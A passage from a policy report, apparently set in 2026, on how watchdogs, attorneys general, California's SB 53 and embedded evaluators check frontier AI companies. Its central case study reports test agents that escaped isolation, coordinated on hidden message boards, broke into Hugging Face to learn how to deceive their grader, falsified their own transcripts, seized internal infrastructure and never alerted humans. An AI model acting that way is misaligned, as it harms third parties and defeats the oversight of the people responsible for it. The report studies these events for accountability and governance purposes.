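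A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. If it does not, members of the public generally cannot sue, but the attorney general can act on their behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit is registered in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, had a say in its restructuring plan. Opponents could not stop the plan themselves, so they appealed to both.

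The advocacy group Public Citizen asked Bonta to look into OpenAI's nonprofit status in January 2024. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofit, labour and philanthropic leaders filed a 29-page petition urging him to investigate. According to a short news item, *A new petition against OpenAI has been filed to the California AG*, they accused the company of abandoning its charitable obligations and letting private interests, particularly Microsoft, profit from a public good. Later that month the Not For Private Gain coalition, whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, asked both officials to stop the plan. It argued that control over the company was the nonprofit's most important asset, and that no sum of money would help it pursue its mission as much. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable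 work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company would still convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and remove the limit on investors' returns. It said it had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general.

That statement is the most direct evidence that the petitions had an effect, but it is hard to know how far to trust it. Crediting civic leaders as well as officials made OpenAI look responsive rather than coerced. Powerful companies and individuals were also pressing for the same result. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had sued over the restructuring, and Meta had written to Bonta asking him to block it.

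### What the attorneys general secured

Bonta and Jennings let the revised plan go ahead on 28 October 2025 in return for 20 concessions, which OpenAI agreed to in a memorandum with California and a parallel document from Delaware. Not For Private Gain has tracked compliance since, and its September 2026 update lets readers compare the main terms with OpenAI's conduct.

| Concession | Position in September 2026 |
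|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security" |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a release | Its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally asked for two delays |
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board |
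| Within a year, a second director will serve only on the nonprofit's board | OpenAI had not named one after ten months |
| The company will give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No public sign of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| The company will report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission | The first report was due soon |

Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's suit is the strongest sign that the concessions affect conduct. He said that the committee's requests for more information had caused further delays and that nobody in the company had pushed back. The nonprofit committee can delay a model, which no evaluator in the earlier sections could do. The public still does not know which models the committee delayed or why, and all its members are part-time.

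The coalition wanted much more, and Not For Private Gain calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public". The limit on investors' returns would have sent extraordinary profits to the nonprofit if OpenAI had become extremely powerful. Without that limit, the nonprofit has an ordinary stake, worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. That is a huge endowment for a charity, but it also gives the nonprofit a financial interest in the company's growth. Two of the directors appointed since the restructuring run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers.

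The coalition also cannot enforce the terms, because it is not a party to either agreement. If OpenAI leaves the second nonprofit-only seat empty, the coalition can only complain to the attorneys general again.

### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

During these negotiations, OpenAI used its right as a party to Musk's lawsuit to subpoena outsiders for relevant documents. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises.

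Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home in the evening. In it, OpenAI requested his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, as well as documents about SB 53, a state AI safety bill that Encode was then promoting. Calvin accused the company of using Musk's suit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said he would happily have told OpenAI whether Musk funded him, but the company had instead asked for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

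Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to file a brief supporting Musk's position. He said the company had good reason to ask who was funding groups that sided with Musk, and that such subpoenas are routine in litigation. Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking Musk's money. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, posted that the episode "doesn't seem great".

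Kwon's explanation justifies asking Encode about its funding and its contacts with Musk, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed Encode's documents on SB 53 or information about the Midas Project's contacts with reporters. The broad requests do not prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, because lawyers often ask for far more than they expect to get. Whatever the motive, the requests were a burden, because a group with a few employees has to hire a lawyer to resist even an excessive demand. The groups had to respond, though they had no power to compel documents from OpenAI.

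### What SB 53 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties apply to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which are those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They may not make misleading statements about whether they follow it. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days.

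The law lets each company write its own framework and makes this previously voluntary commitment binding. Watchdog groups that caught a developer ignoring its framework could only accuse it of hypocrisy before 2026, but they can now argue that it broke the law.

SB 53 also protects employees whose work concerns critical safety risks. The law firm ZwillGen explains that a developer may not stop them from disclosing, openly or anonymously, that its activities endanger public health or safety or that it has broken the Act. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or watchdog groups. Legislators removed contractors from the protection before the bill passed, so it would be little help to an embedded evaluator.

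Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments lowered this maximum from $10 million. They also exempted misleading statements that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

The deterrence model from the report's first section shows how little $1 million adds. With an outside evaluator and no fines, the developer had a 30 per cent chance of losing $60 million. A single maximum SB 53 penalty raises the expected loss from $18 million to $18.3 million:

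*0.3 × (1 + 60) = 18.3*

The original $10 million would have raised it to $21 million. A delay costing $100 million would be worthwhile for the company only if the total penalty were about $273 million, which would take 274 separate violations at the maximum rate. Whatever the true figures, a company with billions in revenue is unlikely to delay an important model to avoid a fine of this size. The publicity of a lawsuit under SB 53, and the documents disclosed in it, may be a greater threat than the fine.

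### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation of a breach within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, which sets out when OpenAI considers a model safe to release. This meant that OpenAI judged it capable of facilitating serious cyber harm. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project argued this category triggered a requirement for extra safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived its operators, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

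OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to the company, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model.

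Calvin, who read the same documents, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitute tests.

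A court would have to consider separately whether OpenAI violated its framework and whether it misdescribed its compliance. The good-faith exception covers misleading statements, so an honest and reasonable misreading might protect OpenAI on the second question. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so if a judge decided that the text required the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it did not would be a weaker defence. But OpenAI wrote the framework, and a judge might give some weight to the company's account of what it meant.

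Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It had announced no case over GPT-5.3-Codex by early December 2026. The office may have found no breach or may still be investigating, but outsiders cannot tell. The Midas Project has no right to a decision, unlike a researcher who applies under Article 40.

The dispute also drew attention to the wording of such frameworks, and OpenAI's next one was narrower. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain describes it as a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to stop developing a model further once it reaches "critical" ability in certain fields, and it covers models used only internally. The new one has no commitment to stop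 development and applies largely to models released outside the company. On outside testing, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

The Preparedness Framework remains in force as company policy, but breaking the newer document is what exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53. A predictable weakness of a law that enforces whatever a company promises is that it gives the company a reason to promise less. Johnston had called the law's floor low for much the same reason, since a developer can adopt almost any plan and change it as needed.

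### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta did act against OpenAI in 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that the company was testing. No watchdog had uncovered the attack. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state decided that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, but the agents had stolen credentials and code. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, now wanted a tougher one.

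California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August. At the end of September, he announced that he had served a subpoena on the company (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Fifteen states also jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

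California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists claims for public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both far older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public by saying that it tested them under strict control. He seeks a court order and penalties. The Unfair Competition Law allows at most $2,500 per violation, but the total can grow large if a court counts each misled customer as a separate violation.

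*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman as saying that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI takes misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) seriously and would keep working constructively with Attorney General Bonta's office.

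The complaint shows unusually clearly what legal power adds to public criticism. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that outsiders could not have worked out from public documents. Yet Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI disputes the suit, and no court has ruled on these claims. If Bonta is right, even an official with subpoena power may have to spend months and go to court to get information that a cooperative company would give an evaluator in a week.

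### How far the attorneys general would have acted anyway

Watchdogs do not always get a visible result, even when an official can act on what they find. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex reached the same official who had won concessions in the restructuring, under a law written for that kind of breach, and brought no visible result. The restructuring itself does fit the idea that watchdogs matter most where an official can act, as do the scorecards, which have no official behind them and no demonstrated effect.

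OpenAI could not safely restructure if the attorneys general objected, and its investor SoftBank could reduce a planned investment if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025. The officials could therefore set conditions without proving anything in court. But when the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, the model was already on sale. To get anything from OpenAI, Bonta would have had to build a case about a disputed sentence in a technical document, and the fine would have been small. Watchdogs therefore seem much more likely to succeed when a company needs an official's consent than when the official has to start a case.

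The timing of the restructuring inquiry weakens the watchdogs' claim to credit. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) dates the inquiry back a year and a half, to about April 2024, which is a year before the two big petitions, so they cannot have started it. Public Citizen sent its letter a few months before the inquiry began, but no public evidence shows that the letter prompted it. Even without pressure from watchdogs, an attorney general would have found it hard to ignore the conversion of such a valuable charity.

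The petitions could still have changed the terms. The negotiations were private, so outsiders cannot match a concession to the group that asked for it. The mission-only rule for safety decisions, which Not For Private Gain considers the most important concession, is close to what the coalition had been arguing for. Bonta also secured a promise that OpenAI would stay in California. That promise has more to do with jobs and taxes than with the coalition's concerns, which suggests that he had his own priorities. The attorneys general would probably have demanded something without the petitions, but organised opposition probably made it harder for them to settle for less.

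Officials had little need for a watchdog to act in the Hugging Face case, because the victim had reported the attack to the police, OpenAI had admitted responsibility, and the story was already international news. Watchdogs can contribute more when a breach is technical and causes no obvious damage, like the one the Midas Project alleged in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex. Such cases also require the most expertise from the officials who receive them. In November 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that Bonta's office was only then planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

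Watchdogs can also keep checking after officials have moved on to other cases. Not For Private Gain has listed eight subjects it wants OpenAI to cover in its first annual report on its mission, including when the Safety and Security Committee has used its authority, what staff the committee has, and what it knew before the attack on Hugging Face. The agreements require a report but give OpenAI considerable discretion over its contents, so the coalition will probably need Bonta or Jennings to ask for whatever the company leaves out.

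## The outside investigation of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment it had meant to keep isolated. Hundreds of the agents left their assigned tasks, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, with help from copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

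Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, and on 20 July found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day and then invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. These investigators read OpenAI's internal records, whereas The Midas Project had only published documents to work from when it made its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

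### METR's call for root-cause inquiries

METR described how such an investigation should work on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wanted AI companies to log every incident in which agents clearly act against people's intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It wanted independent researchers to lead those investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a May report.

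Such an inquiry would first establish what the agents did and how their reasoning developed. It would then look for the cause in their training, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour. A company that skips this step may block the route its agents took without removing the tendency that led them to look for it. METR also wanted investigators to judge whether the company's planned remedies would address the cause.

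OpenAI gave the investigators some of the access that METR had asked for:

| What METR wanted for a thorough inquiry | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for the period covered |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
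| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because causes in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises |

METR had also said that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and this was an investigation of that kind.

### The terms

METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

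OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about the test.

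The topics excluded from the investigation matter more than the questions it covered. The investigators could not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned remedies were also out of scope. Nor could the investigators study the agents' use of unauthorised message boards, which had begun in May, or their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

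As usual, METR took no fee but accepted free computing credits, worth about $400,000. Without them, three people could not have analysed more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. Almost all the evidence was non-public, so in principle the company could have removed most of the findings. The investigators were still free to describe the scope and terms of their work, and to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text. They stated that it had not. These terms were better than the publication veto that METR (2025) had accepted a year earlier, when it reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss.

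OpenAI also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators' private report to the company had more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They left out one passage that was not among the thirty because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it. The limit therefore does the most harm when the evidence is ambiguous, because that is when readers most need the original words.

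### How the investigators found out what was missing

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice.

| Visit | Main records available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to study them | Evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
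| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | A nearly complete record of the agents who used the board |

Between the first two visits, the investigators told OpenAI that it could either supply much broader data or have them proceed with what they had and describe the gaps in their report. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that assembling the broader data would take substantial extra time.

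The investigators then measured how much was missing from the transcripts of individual agents' actions by checking them against messages that agents had posted on a shared board. If the transcripts were complete, every message's author should appear in them. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could identify the author of only three.

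The sample of 15 messages was so small that, by a standard calculation, tracing three of them is consistent with a true share anywhere between about 4 and 48 per cent. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then collected a fuller set of transcripts using a simple search much like one the investigators had proposed. The investigators then repeated their test on 100 messages of all kinds, and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

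The investigators had no power to order OpenAI to hand over more transcripts, but they could show publicly that most were missing. That probably helped persuade the company to provide more, although OpenAI's staff, whom Wijk and colleagues call "very forthcoming", also seem to have wanted a better report.

The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the last visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which a report based on the original two days would have missed. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them apparently small tests.

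OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so comparing them could not reveal an agent that was missing from both. The company attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had.

The analysis is a weaker part of the investigation. The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The model missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. When one agent submitted malicious code under an innocent description, the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

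### What each report told the public

The investigators and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August. Forlini (2026) compared the two in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and credited the outside team with new details about how the agents had organised themselves. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

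The outside report also corrected the usual explanation of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had obtained improperly. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check. OpenAI had written that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers they needed within hours of finding one another.

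This difference matters for prevention. If the agents had only been looking for answers, hiding the answers better might have been a reasonable remedy, but agents trying to deceive their graders would still have a reason to break in.

In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human and none that had alerted one. Many gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. All these findings depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts, so they are better evidence of a general pattern than of exact numbers.

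Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the specific prompt it gave the agents. The outside report describes some of its contents. OpenAI instructed the agents to use one intended method and warned them that other methods would fail, so it had not told them to do what they did.

However, OpenAI itself disclosed the facts that reflect worst on it. On 27 June an alert led its staff to agents misbehaving in the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the attack began. The company conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

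OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this voluntarily. But the outside investigators had agreed not to assess the company's response and did not see its report before publication, so they could not confirm these facts or look for others that OpenAI had omitted. Two weeks later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) was still asking OpenAI when its Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and what role the committee had played in overseeing the work with independent auditors.

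### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July, before the investigators arrived. In its August report, OpenAI announced stricter isolation for risky research, a clearer procedure for responding to incidents, and automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning throughout training and testing. OpenAI expects staff who receive an alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

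These changes are substantial, but there is little evidence that the investigation caused them. OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its analysis, but did not attribute any item in its plan of action to the investigators. Hugging Face's disclosure, the police report and the publicity would probably have led to much the same plan even without the investigation.

The investigation also could not test OpenAI's remedies, because its terms excluded them. OpenAI says its new monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An outside team with the transcripts could have checked this claim by running the monitor on them.

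The investigation's clearest effect was to improve the evidence. OpenAI repeated the investigators' test of its data, confirmed that most of the relevant transcripts were missing from the set it had supplied, and assembled a better set.

### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics in the AI safety community welcomed the report but objected to the conditions of the investigation. Some asked why OpenAI had excluded the agents' later takeover of parts of its own infrastructure, which was arguably as alarming as the attack on Hugging Face. Others pointed out that the investigators could not run the main model, and that using one of the attackers to analyse the attack would fail badly if AI systems were deliberately covering for one another. The harshest criticism was that no other industry would call this independent, because OpenAI could redact the report, withdraw the free computing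 or not invite anyone next time.

The investigators partly concede that last point. They write in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. OpenAI commented on four successive versions, and the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

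The investigators say they stand by their substantive claims and defend the investigation as an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still going on, so they could question staff and request data before either side had settled on an account. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and extended the work when the data proved inadequate. If they had refused these terms, the public would have had only OpenAI's version. The precedent has held up to some extent, since OpenAI agreed in November to admit METR and three other organisations as embedded evaluators.

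Both sides have a good case because they are judging different things. The investigation was clearly better than none, and the investigators' openness about its limits makes the report more trustworthy. But openness does not repair the damage described in the footnote, because readers can see a marked redaction but not where the investigators softened a sentence in advance. A better contract could widen the scope and abolish the redaction right, but investigators would still fear losing the next invitation unless they had a right to enter that did not depend on the company.

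### The comparison with an accident board

Some critics wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has. This federal agency investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents. It has a few hundred staff and funding from Congress, and it is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes aviation rules.

| Power | METR and Redwood investigators | NTSB |
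|---|---|---|
| To criticise in public | Yes, within confidentiality terms | Yes |
| To obtain access | By invitation, for dates OpenAI chose | By law, with a scope the Board decides |
| To publish without a veto | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Yes, within legal limits on trade secrets and cockpit recordings |
| To compel information | No | Yes, by subpoena |
| To order a change or a halt | No | No |
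| To penalise | No | No, apart from minor penalties, though a court can punish defiance of a subpoena |

The NTSB cannot make an airline or manufacturer adopt its recommendations, but by its own count recipients have acted favourably on more than 80 per cent of them. One reason is that many go to the FAA, which can turn a recommendation into a binding rule. The Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to each recommendation made to the department and give reasons for refusing any part of it. METR's investigators had no remit to recommend remedies. An AI accident board would establish facts more reliably than METR could, but its advice might carry less weight than the NTSB's because no American regulator has authority over frontier AI comparable to the FAA's over aviation.

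Like METR, the Board depends on help from the companies it investigates, because the manufacturer usually knows the aircraft best. It admits them as "parties" that supply experts and documents, but it writes the analysis itself. It can also restrict a party that breaks the rules, whereas the investigators at OpenAI could themselves lose access. In 2024, the Board decided that Boeing had improperly talked to reporters about the investigation of a panel that blew out of a 737 in flight. It cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation and said it would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing.

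The rules on cockpit recordings resemble OpenAI's limit on excerpts. The Board may not publish the audio, to protect the crew's privacy, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. An AI accident board could protect trade secrets in the same way by letting investigators, rather than the developer, decide which of an agent's words the public needs to see.

American law also bars the use of the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to obstruct the Board. METR's report has no such protection, so a developer's lawyers have good reason to keep an outside inquiry away from questions about fault. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November. Lawmakers who wanted fuller cooperation might have to offer developers similar protection, which would disadvantage victims who need evidence.

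The comparison is weakest on how investigators learn of an accident. Plane crashes are hard to hide, and operators must notify the Board of them immediately. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, which noticed the attack and disclosed it. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might never have heard of it. An AI accident board would therefore need companies to have a duty to report accidents, as well as its own right to investigate them.

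### The October dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, but did not say what the researchers had disclosed or to whom.

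Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him he was being fired because of how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job and the company had given him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

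Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still reveal something the company had a right to protect, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more harshly against people who have become inconvenient. The public evidence is too limited to determine how far each account is true. It is also unclear whether Korbak's communications with METR concerned the Hugging Face investigation or other work.

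The dismissals may make future investigations harder, whichever account is right. The METR and Redwood team relied on conversations with OpenAI's researchers to understand how the company had assembled its data. Employees now know that a colleague says he lost his job over his dealings with an evaluator, and OpenAI has not explained publicly what he did wrong. Cautious employees might answer only what they are asked. The three researchers warned in their letter that communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

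An accident board could subpoena such an employee, but METR depends on employees feeling free to talk, and SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover what they tell a private evaluator. OpenAI could reduce the problem without a new law by publishing rules on what its staff may tell outside investigators and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

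## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic began on 12 August and took eleven weeks. In it, METR examined the broader question of how much AI is speeding up AI development. METR published its answer on 5 November, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The September pledge and the October terms

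In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it had become better at building its successors. He also feared that agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage.

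Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, though he wrote that the steps of his plan need not happen strictly in order. Anthropic immediately committed to giving this access, and he called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

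On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this access. Six METR staff received company hardware and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

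Anthropic took on these obligations voluntarily. It has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but no American law requires it to keep METR in its offices, so it can ask the evaluators to leave at any time.

Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It hoped evaluators would see that information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. In November, the evaluators were able to share their main conclusions but much less of the evidence.

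Anthropic also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, as an evaluator, and said it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. The largest partner is the consulting firm Accenture. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess their alignment. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

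Accenture is a less obvious choice than METR. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers believing that AI is safe. Anthropic regards Accenture's experience with adoption as an advantage, because Accenture knows how large organisations use the models. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

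### METR's money, ties and earlier work at Anthropic

In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. This is a large sum for a nonprofit, but it has to pay for all of METR's work, from testing AI agents to investigating incidents. By comparison, Accenture plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year.

METR, a nonprofit, has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all of which have given it free access to their models. It also works with the UK's AI Security Institute, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, and belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. METR's staff can therefore compare practice across companies, which a regulator new to the subject would find hard, but METR needs the goodwill of nearly every company it might have to criticise.

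METR already knew Anthropic well when its evaluators began working inside the company. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, documents in which the company argues that its models pose little danger of catastrophe. In March 2026, a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

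The May 2026 review shows that METR was willing to embarrass Anthropic. In February, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly accelerate AI research before it could do all of it.

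METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, based on its own tests since the model's release and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what the company first submitted.

Other METR work gives Anthropic much more control over the wording. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and published a summary on 9 November. METR (2026) explains that it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. The summary covers what METR knew on 23 September from limited access, and METR refers readers to the longer assessment for its broader understanding.

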